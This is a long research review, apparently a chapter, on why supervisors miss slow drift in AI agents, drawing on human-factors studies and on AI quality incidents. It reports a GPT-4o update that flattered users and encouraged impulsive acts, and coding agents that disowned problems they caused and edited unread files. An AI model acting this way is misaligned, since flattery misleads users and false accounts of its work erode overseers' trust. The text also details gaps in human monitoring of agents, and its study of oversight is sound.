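Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion. According to the official investigation, there were 275 in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. That rate is about 25 times the most that the later guidance allows over any ten minutes. Nobody could have assessed each alarm before the next one arrived.

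HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several failures. The control panel graphics gave no overview of the process, staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, and the plant had earlier been modified without an assessment of the consequences. Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion. The failures also made each other worse. An overview comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it might have shown the problem hours earlier, and operators busy with alarms had little chance of working this out for themselves.

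The alarms at Milford Haven may have been correct but redundant, because one fault can push many readings past their limits. Agents can produce the same pattern. If a changed login setting locks 30 agents out of the company's database, a dashboard could show 30 failed runs, hundreds of retries and a sharp fall in completed work. A supervisor dealing with the lockout would be unlikely to notice that one agent's edits had been getting less substantial since March.

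### Alarms as a way of directing attention

David Woods, who helped study the voice loops at mission control, argued in 1995 that the number of alarms is only part of the problem. An alarm redirects someone's attention, much as a colleague does by pointing at something. In a hospital, cockpit or control room, a fault keeps disturbing the process while people diagnose it and try to keep things running. Alarms therefore tend to come when people are busiest, and people have to interrupt their work before they can tell whether an alarm is worth the interruption.

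On this view, a good signal can be picked up in the background and carries enough partial information to show what it refers to, so people can judge its importance without leaving their current task. Flight controllers could do this with the voice loops, because a few overheard words were usually enough to decide whether to listen more closely. If a buzzer sounds the same for a stuck valve and a routine repair, the operator has to stop and look every time.

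Many warnings about agents would work like the buzzer. A supervisor who reads "Anomaly detected: billing agent" learns almost nothing until they open the trace. A more useful warning might read: "The billing agent has read about 10 files per edit for seven days, down from 12. The change began around the day of the harness update." The cumulative sum provides all of this except the harness update, which is in the operator's record of changes. With this warning, the supervisor can decide in a few seconds whether to look now, later or not at all.

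Woods's argument also applies to the timing of warnings. AWS recommends escalating security problems immediately and sending changes in behaviour for human review, partly because teams that treat every anomaly as equally urgent end up ignoring the real ones. A decline that has taken two months will rarely get much worse within a few days, so a drift warning doesn't need to interrupt anyone. It could wait for a weekly review, when the supervisor has an hour to read some edits and compare them with the first month's figures.

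## Why do attentive people miss gradual change?

A supervisor who spends an hour each week reading an agent's edits can still miss a decline that is plain in the record. Psychologists have measured several separate reasons: the person may have been watching for too long, may have come to rely on a system that behaves consistently, or may be looking for something that is rare or changes slowly.

### Long watches

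During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and missed more of them as each flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer that moved in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Later researchers called this the vigilance decrement, and in many of their experiments accuracy stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes.

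*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, recounts that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement, while urging people to pay special attention did nothing. Psychologists still disagree about what gets worse. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people become less willing to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in sensitivity, the d-prime of signal detection theory. Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and people must compare each one with a remembered standard. But a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found falls in sensitivity across a much wider range of tasks.

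Some of those falls may come from how researchers calculate d-prime. Suppose a watcher starts with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which gives a d-prime of 3.0, and then becomes more cautious. If sensitivity stays the same, the hit rate might drop to 57% and the false-alarm rate to 0.2%. An experimenter who shows only 100 harmless events can't tell 0.2% from 1%. If the experimenter uses 1% both times, d-prime appears to fall to 2.5. More recent analyses suggest that people sometimes stop paying attention altogether for a moment, which can also look like lower sensitivity.

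The remedy depends on the cause. People who have become too cautious, like Supervisor B in the earlier example, need encouragement to speak up, while people whose attention lapses probably need a break.

Part of the decline may come from people learning how rare the signals are. Craig found support for this in 30 published studies, in which people began by reporting signals more often than they occurred, then adjusted towards the true rate. A supervisor who already knows that faults are rare might therefore show little decline during a review only because they were reluctant to report anything from the start.

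### Steady automation

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less when it has usually been right. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures than people in the switching group.

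When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. They could see the failures, but when they had other work to do, as most supervisors do, they seem to have given less attention to a routine whose behaviour they thought they knew.

Checking less can be sensible. After 60 sound edits in a row, a supervisor can reasonably infer that fewer than one edit in 20 has a fault, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. But if the agent has since drifted, the inference no longer holds, because those edits are evidence of how it worked before the drift.

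Experience doesn't seem to protect people from complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. People can also lose skill when they stop doing the work themselves, but that is a separate problem.

### Rare faults

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people searching pictures for a target are much more likely to miss it when few of the pictures contain one. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, where cancer is rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. According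 to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, a news report on the study, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session. The two settings also differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

People can also miss a target because it is much rarer than the others they are looking for. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a security-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A supervisor may likewise miss a mistake that agents make twice a year, even if they are good at spotting the ones agents make every week.

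People searching for rare targets tend to give up sooner and to dismiss targets they have looked at. Their attention may also wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, people reported whether they had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering explained most of the extra misses in the 10% group. In many analyses that already included mind wandering, adding the target's rarity barely improved predictions of misses.

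Dewis and colleagues still expect rarity to have some direct effect, because much earlier research points to one. Their evidence that rarity makes minds wander is also mixed. The low-frequency group reported clearly more mind-wandering only after displays that contained a T, even though nobody could know in advance which displays those would be.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the display they had not looked at. The researchers had more success when they mixed 50 displays with planted targets into 250 ordinary ones and told people afterwards whether they had found each planted target. People then found more of the real targets, but later experiments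 showed that the planted targets had to resemble the real ones closely. Planting rounding errors in the billing agent's work would probably help its supervisor find other rounding errors, but it probably wouldn't help the supervisor notice that the agent had stopped asking for permission.

These results seem to conflict with Stanton's, in which the share of target alarms did not affect detection. One possible reason is that an alarm draws attention to itself, while a person searching a picture or a trace decides when to stop looking.

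### Slow changes in full view

People often miss a large change to a picture if a blank screen briefly interrupts their view. Psychologists call this change blindness, and they had assumed that without an interruption, the change would attract attention. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, tested this assumption with photographs that dissolved into altered versions over 12 seconds. A chimney might fade from a house, or an object might change colour. Participants knew that something would change and searched for it, and at the end they clicked where they thought the change had happened.

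| How the change happened | Added or removed objects found | Colour changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly | 97% | 92% |
| During a quarter-second blank screen | 57% | 41% |
| Gradually, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| Not shown: people guessed from one picture | 16% | 20% |

The true detection rates are probably lower, because some correct clicks were lucky guesses. If people who saw no colour change guessed right 20% of the time, only about 14% really saw the gradual changes ((31 − 20)/(100 − 20)). Larger changes were not reliably easier to find.

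Simons and colleagues suggest that people expect any visible change to catch their eye, so they don't try to memorise the scene. When they know a blank screen is coming, they try harder to remember it. One woman in a pilot study devised her own strategy of studying the colours at the start, closing her eyes until the end, and then comparing the final picture with her memory.

Reading an agent's trace every day is a little like watching one picture gradually dissolve into another. Comparing this week's edits with a memory of the first week's is more like seeing the two pictures separated by a blank screen, and people missed about half the changes even when the gap lasted only a quarter of a second. A supervisor with both sets of edits open can compare them without relying on memory.

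### From minutes to weeks

Apart from the mammography study, these experiments lasted minutes or hours, and *The vigilance decrement* itself urges caution in applying laboratory results to real work. Of these effects, the decrement is probably the least relevant to slow drift, because a careless edit stays in the trace, while Mackworth's double steps were over in a moment. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline over a watch when the signal stays in view. Fatigue could still matter if a supervisor reads traces for an hour without a break.

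Complacency could be stronger over weeks than over 20 minutes, because the supervisor sees a much longer run of consistent work, but the 1993 experiment can't confirm this. The evidence on rarity applies better to long periods, since it includes nine months of clinical practice. But unlike radiologists, who know what they are looking for, a supervisor may not know what form drift will take.

The photograph experiment is the loosest comparison to supervision, because nobody can watch an eight-week decline the way they might watch a chimney fade from a picture. Simons and colleagues' participants also knew that every trial contained a change, which no supervisor can assume. However, they couldn't go back to the first picture, while a supervisor can look back at an agent's earlier work. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a gradual change will attract attention by itself, but it doesn't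 estimate how many drifting agents people would miss.

A longer period also gives supervisors more chances to notice drift. If a supervisor has a 10% chance of noticing any one thin edit, they have an 88% chance of noticing at least one of 20, provided they judge each one independently. The real chance is lower if, as Klein and colleagues predicted, excusing one anomaly makes the next easier to excuse. Over weeks, people may see the signs repeatedly and get used to them.

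### Exceptions that become normal

Whole organisations can get used to warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas wasn't supposed to damage these seals, but it had on several earlier flights. Engineers examined the damage, concluded that the seals still had enough margin, and came to treat such damage as expected. One of the seals failed when Challenger launched on an unusually cold morning.

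Vaughan argued that most of the people involved followed their procedures and did not knowingly take reckless risks. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the last one, which served as a rolling baseline. If the billing agent's supervisor accepts 11 files per edit because 12 was fine, and then 10 because 11 was fine, nine such decisions will take the agent down to 3.

The engineers had noticed, measured and discussed the damage, so closer observation would not have helped. They had explained it in a way that made each flight without a disaster look like further evidence of safety.

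### The reactor head at Davis-Besse

Workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio also had visible signs of trouble. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If the water leaks, it turns to steam and leaves behind the acid, which can corrode steel.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were repairing a cracked nozzle in the reactor vessel's steel head when the nozzle tipped to one side. Beside it they found a cavity with an area of 20 to 30 square inches, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. Acid had eaten through 6.63 inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to withstand that pressure, was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. The *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002) from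 FENOC, the plant's operator, concluded that the corrosion had probably continued for several years.

During that time, boric acid and fine particles of corroded metal had clogged filters in the plant's radiation monitoring system, and acid had built up on the air coolers. FENOC's investigators later examined both as early indicators of the leak. The acid deposits on the head also had rust among them. A report by the GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, includes a picture of the rust and deposits as the plant showed them to the NRC's resident inspector in 2000.

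Joints above the head sometimes leaked, which gave the deposits a familiar explanation. The NRC and the industry knew that acid from those joints could hide signs of a leaking nozzle. They didn't see the deposits as a serious danger, because they expected the escaping water to leave dry crystals, which cause little corrosion. But tests had shown that acid in solution could remove about four inches of steel a year, enough to get through the head in 20 months. A leak too small for the plant's instruments to measure directly could cause this corrosion.

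In 1993, the industry had concluded that staff would spot boric acid during inspections long before this kind of damage became dangerous, and the NRC agreed. But staff at the plant were used to seeing acid on the head, so more of it was a poor warning. The high pipe temperature at Three Mile Island was also a poor warning because operators had grown used to it.

The NRC's task force judged the damage preventable, and blamed the NRC and the industry as well as the plant. Normalisation doesn't explain all of the failure. Many NRC staff, for instance, didn't know about the corrosion tests, so they can't have grown used to the results. The investigators also knew about the cavity when they looked for signs, which makes a clogged filter seem more telling than it would have at the time. But there had been relevant warnings. Several times, plants had found a leak, postponed repairs because they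 expected little corrosion, and later discovered much more. This had happened at least twice at Davis-Besse.

### Going sour

Clogged filters, dirty air coolers and rusty deposits are different problems, and staff can deal with each by cleaning. FENOC's list of management issues includes the need for "collective significance reviews", in which someone considers what several minor reports might mean together.

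Anaesthetists face the same difficulty when a patient is "going sour". Blood pressure dips, the heart speeds up a little, and the patient needs slightly more oxygen. Each change has common, harmless causes, and treating it may bring the reading back to normal for a while. The patient shows several different symptoms, whereas the engineers at Challenger accepted more and more of a single kind of damage.

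Suppose one patient in 100 is deteriorating, and each of six signs is twice as common in those patients as in stable ones. Any one sign raises the chance of deterioration only from 1% to 2%. If all six appear, and they occur independently within each group, the chance is 39% (odds of 2⁶ to 99). A doctor who explains away each sign and then forgets it will never put the chance above 2%. The same can happen if six people each see one sign.

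A running list of oddities would help, but harmless ones accumulate too. Over eight weeks, even a billing agent that works properly may lose a cent, write a vague summary, skip a test and make a few strange retries. Six oddities in one afternoon would be more worrying than six in two months. To interpret the list, the supervisor needs to know roughly how many oddities a properly working agent produces in the same amount of work.

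## Have people noticed AI degradation that tests missed?

Companies that run AI models receive thousands of user complaints about odd behavior, many with no clear cause. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of three declines that people had noticed while most of the companies' tests looked normal. A change or fault in what the company was running caused each decline, so none was a case of a single agent slowly picking up bad habits. But to the people affected, they looked much like drift, because the work got worse and no error message explained why.

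### A model that "felt" slightly off

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked updates to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Staff ran evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. Experienced testers also talked to the new version at length, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one. For the April 2025 update, the evaluations generally looked good and the A/B users seemed to like the model. OpenAI launched it even though some of the expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

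The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

The testers had noticed a problem but hadn't identified it as sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing, and none of the evaluations used to approve launches measured it. Whoever made the decision had to weigh good results against the testers' vague unease.

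The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, so the testers' impression was more independent evidence.

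OpenAI said it would now block launches over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

OpenAI doesn't say how many earlier updates had felt off to someone and turned out fine. If one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones, only 23% of their objections will be right. Cancelling every update that felt off would then be wasteful, but it would be reasonable to take a few days to find out what the testers were reacting to. OpenAI already had researchers studying emotional reliance and the way models mirror their users, and they might have been able to design a test for what the testers had noticed.

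### Wrong servers and missing words

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traces a month of worse answers from Claude to three bugs. From 5 August 2025, one bug sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

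The second bug began on 25 August, when a wrong setting occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and code contained syntax errors. The third began at about the same time, when engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a deeper fault that sometimes excluded the most likely next token. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

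The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that by late August, developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the problems they described. In its postmortem, quoted by Willison (2025), the company attributes this partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users had not submitted them as feedback.

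Averaging across all requests would have made the first bug hard to see in any case. Suppose a misrouted request was 20 percentage points more likely to fail. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall success rate would fall by 0.16 points, and in the worst hour, with 16% misrouted, it would fall by 3.2. Both drops would have looked like ordinary variation, because two runs of a 1,000-question test with a normal pass rate of 80% can differ by about 3.5 points by chance.

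Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too, so one person could have a bad conversation from beginning to end while a colleague noticed nothing. McAllister reports that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Under the same assumption, someone stuck on the wrong server would have experienced the full 20-point drop. Users may therefore have noticed the problem first, without needing any special feel for the model, because they saw individual conversations instead of the average.

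Users were less successful at explaining the degradation. Some speculated that Anthropic was restricting the model to save computing power or had quietly replaced it. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand, and attributed the problems entirely to the bugs. Still, the company's status notes, *Model output quality* (2025), credit detailed reports from the community with helping engineers identify and isolate the bugs.

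### Three steps that looked like one slope

In spring 2026, users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* found three causes, all in the harness or its settings:

| | Lower default effort | Lost reasoning | Length limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 4 March | 26 March | 16 April |
| Ended | 7 April | 10 April | 20 April |
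| Sessions affected | Those left on the default setting | Those resumed after an hour idle | Those using the new standing instructions |
| Effect | The agent seemed less intelligent | It became forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tool | It wrote worse code |
| Test results before release | Slightly lower intelligence, much less waiting | No problem found | No problem found |

The tests partly detected the first change. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program looked frozen. Its evaluations showed a small loss, which the company accepted and later called the wrong tradeoff.

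The second change was meant to save money. An agent's earlier reasoning normally stays in its context as a record of why it made each edit. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, the harness was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, but a bug made it clear the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less information about why it had chosen its approach.

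This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and employees' own use of the program. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. One of them hid the bug in most command-line sessions even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, which found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 with all the relevant code, but not when it ran on Opus 4.6. That is encouraging, though people already knew this code was faulty.

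The third change was an instruction to the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and generally no more than 100 in its final reply. Several weeks of internal testing found no problem. Complaints then led Anthropic to run a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that users' symptoms depended on when they worked and which features they used. A user who had already set effort to high and never left a session idle would have had no trouble from these changes until 16 April, while one who kept the defaults and left sessions idle for long periods could have run into all three.

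Together, these separate changes looked like one broad decline, partly because people take time to notice a change. Suppose the lower effort setting matters only for hard tasks, and each user has a 10% chance of meeting one on any day. About half the users would have met the problem after a week, and 89% after three weeks. The number of people complaining would rise throughout those three weeks, even though the program had changed on a single day. The second fault arrived just as that rise would have been levelling off, and started another. None of the three changes was in effect from about 10 to 16 April, but people who had lost trust in the agent had little reason to notice. A cumulative sum of daily complaints might have detected the rise, but it would have shown when people noticed the change, which could be well after it happened.

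Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. It has since promised to have more employees use the exact version customers use, run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the standing instructions, and release risky changes gradually.

### An audit of 234,760 actions

Some users backed their complaints with logs. In April 2026, a post on Claude Code's GitHub page argued that the agent could no longer handle complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the account to Stella Laurenzo, who holds that position. The evidence came from the logs of Ben Vanik, a programmer who published the same audit under the name benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude wrote up the audit, which covers 6,852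 session files and 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as reading or editing a file).

The main finding closely resembles the story of the billing agent. From 30 January to 12 February, the agents read 6.6 files for each edit they made. From 8 to 23 March, they read 2.0. The weekly figures can be set beside the changes that Anthropic has acknowledged:

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Changes to Claude Code that week |
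|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Model starts deciding how long to reason |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug starts clearing old reasoning |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Other measures got worse too. The share of edits to files that the agent had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. Users interrupted the agent 0.9 times per thousand tool calls in the first period and 5.9 times in March. This increase suggests that the agent was not reading less because it had become more efficient, since users would then have had less reason to stop it.

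However, the baseline is weak. Reading was already falling during the "good" fortnight, and the percentages imply that this period contained only about 1,160 edits, compared with roughly 15,000 in the March period. Changes in the work might also account for some of the fall. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. By early March, he was running five to ten or more across ten projects. About a quarter of March's requests came from agents that other agents had started, partly to do research, which could have reduced how much the main agents read themselves.

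The audit's most striking number is also its least reliable. A script checked the agent's last message whenever the agent tried to stop, looking for more than 30 phrases such as "should I continue" and "not caused by my changes". It flagged a message 173 times in the 17 days from 8 March, and never before then. But Vanik doesn't say when the script was installed, and because it checks only live messages, it could not have recorded anything before that. The audit also describes the script as unnecessary during the good period. Vanik added each phrase after a specific incident, so the list was built to match behaviour that had already caused trouble.

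The audit also counts how often users had to correct an agent for disowning a problem, which was six times before 8 March and 13 times after. The behaviour therefore wasn't new, but on this measure it roughly doubled. A fair comparison would require searching the surviving February messages for the same phrases, and the audit reports no such search. The detector's totals are also inconsistent, with the categories adding up to 149 and the daily counts to 176. Neither problem would change the overall picture much, but anyone relying on the figures should recount them first.

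### What hiding the reasoning changed

The audit attributed the decline to a change in early March, when Claude Code stopped showing the model's reasoning. The share of reasoning hidden rose from almost none on 5 March to all of it on 12 March, and passed half on 8 March, the day users reported the decline. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display. He said the model still reasoned as before and users could turn the summaries back on.

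The audit's own figures support Cherny on this point. Each block of reasoning carries a signature whose length closely correlates with the length of the reasoning, so Vanik could estimate how much the model had written even when the text was hidden. The estimated median fell from about 2,200 characters at the start of February to 720 by the end of the month, before the text disappeared. It was 560 in the first five days of March and 600 once all of the text was hidden. Hiding the reasoning could still have made supervision harder, since some users in the same discussion said they read it to catch mistakes or work out what had gone wrong.

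Cherny offered two other explanations for the shorter reasoning. When Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February, the model began setting its own reasoning length, and in early March the default effort dropped to medium. The first change fits the audit's timing well, since about two-thirds of the fall in reading between the weeks of 9 February and 30 March happened in the week starting 16 February. But that change came with a new model, which might have read less anyway.

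In five transcripts from another user, Cherny found that effort had been set to high throughout and that the model had produced no reasoning in the turns where it made things up. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning off the automatic adjustment, but the user tried it and soon reported similarly poor results. Vanik described the same shallow reasoning with effort at maximum and the adjustment turned off, which neither of Cherny's explanations would account for.

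Anthropic's postmortem, published about two weeks later, supports part of Laurenzo's diagnosis. Two of the three causes it lists made the agent worse by making it reason less or lose its earlier reasoning. The postmortem doesn't list the hidden display as a cause. The earliest change it describes dates from 4 March, after most of the fall in Vanik's reading figures, and it doesn't mention the February switch. According to both the postmortem and the audit, users had a real problem in March, but the two don't explain the same decline.

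Meanwhile, users had trouble getting the company to take them seriously. Fortune (2026) reports that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response.

### The prime-number test

A measurement can also make a complaint look stronger than it is. In the summer of 2023, many users said GPT-4 was getting worse. That July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many people took this as proof that the users were right.

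Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. They tried numbers that weren't, and concluded that the March version nearly always answered "prime" while the June version nearly always answered "not prime". A model that always says "prime" scores 100% on an all-prime test and 50% on a balanced one, even if it can't tell primes from other numbers. In signal detection terms, the model's threshold had moved, but on the all-prime test this looked like a loss of sensitivity.

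The original researchers later added non-prime numbers to the test, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked. They had also reported that far less of GPT-4's code would run as submitted, but the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as errors.

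Vanik's phrase detector has a similar weakness. It looked only for bad habits from March, so an agent with different bad habits in January would have scored zero. In both cases, the flaw undermines the number but doesn't show that the people complaining were wrong.

### How far to trust a wave of complaints

Willison (2025) thought one of the August 2025 faults, which lasted 56.5 hours, was worth reporting because complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded. After the 2026 postmortem, Willison (2026) again noted that the complaints had been about real problems. These cases show that users can be right, but not how often. A company has much more reason to publish a postmortem when it finds a fault than when it investigates complaints and finds nothing.

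Some users will complain even if the agent hasn't changed. Suppose a user gives an agent ten jobs a week, and each has a 20% chance of failing. At least half the jobs will fail in about 3.3% of weeks. With 100,000 such users, that will happen to about 3,300 people each week. If 1% of them post about it, there will be 33 complaints. If a popular post then persuades 5% of them to speak up, the number will rise to more than 160 with no change in the agent.

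People may also change how they use an agent. In 2023, Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, denied that GPT-4 had become less capable and suggested that people notice more faults as they use a model more heavily. Early success can lead people to give an agent harder work, as when Vanik went from a few sessions to ten projects. An unchanged agent would then fail more often, and its user would remember it as better than it now seemed.

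Specific complaints are easier to trust, and Tang and colleagues' reviewers judged nearly all the ones they checked to be genuine. Anyone can read the conversation to check whether an agent broke an instruction, but checking whether it has got worse since February also requires knowing how it worked then. Anthropic says that when users report that an agent feels worse, teams without evaluations can't distinguish a real decline from noise.

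For the 2026 faults, Anthropic gives the most credit to people who used its feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. Vanik's logs were much larger than any such example, but the tasks in them kept changing. A supervisor who had saved a dozen tasks from early February could have run each one several times in March and counted the files the agents read. If the agents still read far less on the same tasks, the larger number of projects could not have caused the drop.

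## How often do people catch hidden faults in an agent's work?

Complaints can show that users noticed a decline, but not how many declines they missed. Experiments with planted faults can count both.

### Silent defects in six small programs

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Once the checks passed, they decided when the work was finished.

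People found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 silent-defect tasks, or 39%. A 72nd task had no usable result. The rate depended heavily on the defect. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of 12 people caught this. Another task was to merge overlapping classes in a room's timetable. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became one. Only one of 12 people caught that. The average for the six chosen defects is therefore a poor guide to how many a supervisor would catch in other work.

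Hardly anyone accepted the code without a further look. The researchers traced how far each attempt at checking got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading the code. They missed the most defects early on, when they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its work without saying what to check. Even a sensible test could miss a defect. In the billing task, a test with a cancelled charge would have passed despite the error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero. In five tasks, people had a result that exposed the defect but didn't see what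 it meant, much like the trainee nurse who had all four of the baby's falling temperatures.

Detection rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second. Participants aimed their checks better and more often understood the results, though they were no more likely to do extra checking. Between rounds, they had seen how their first three solutions turned out, and one said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning that faults were common. The agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, and few supervisors will see that error rate in an agent they have chosen to keep. However, some participants said they would check more carefully if the stakes were higher, so the detection rate in real work could be higher or lower.

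Dissanayake and colleagues don't report the false-alarm rate, which is how often people suspected correct code. Without it, readers can't calculate d-prime or know whether people in the second round had become better at telling good code from bad or only more suspicious of all code.

### Confidence, care and skill

People who missed a defect were usually sure of their work. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking people how sure they were would have revealed little about whether they had missed the defect, since average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed it and 4.12 when they had missed it. Confidence barely fell in the second round, even though people had seen their earlier results.

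Asking people how thoroughly they had checked would have helped a bit more in predicting whether they had missed a defect. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the one they caught. But they gave the ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough. People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but part of the extra time presumably went on fixing the code. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict whether someone would miss a defect.

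More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners in Python fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often gave AI agents long tasks were not measurably more thorough or successful than people who rarely did. That may be partly because the researchers controlled which faults the agent made, so experience with other agents could not have taught participants which faults to expect from this one.

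### After a visible failure

When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). One possible explanation is that a failure makes people alert and a single success makes them relax again.

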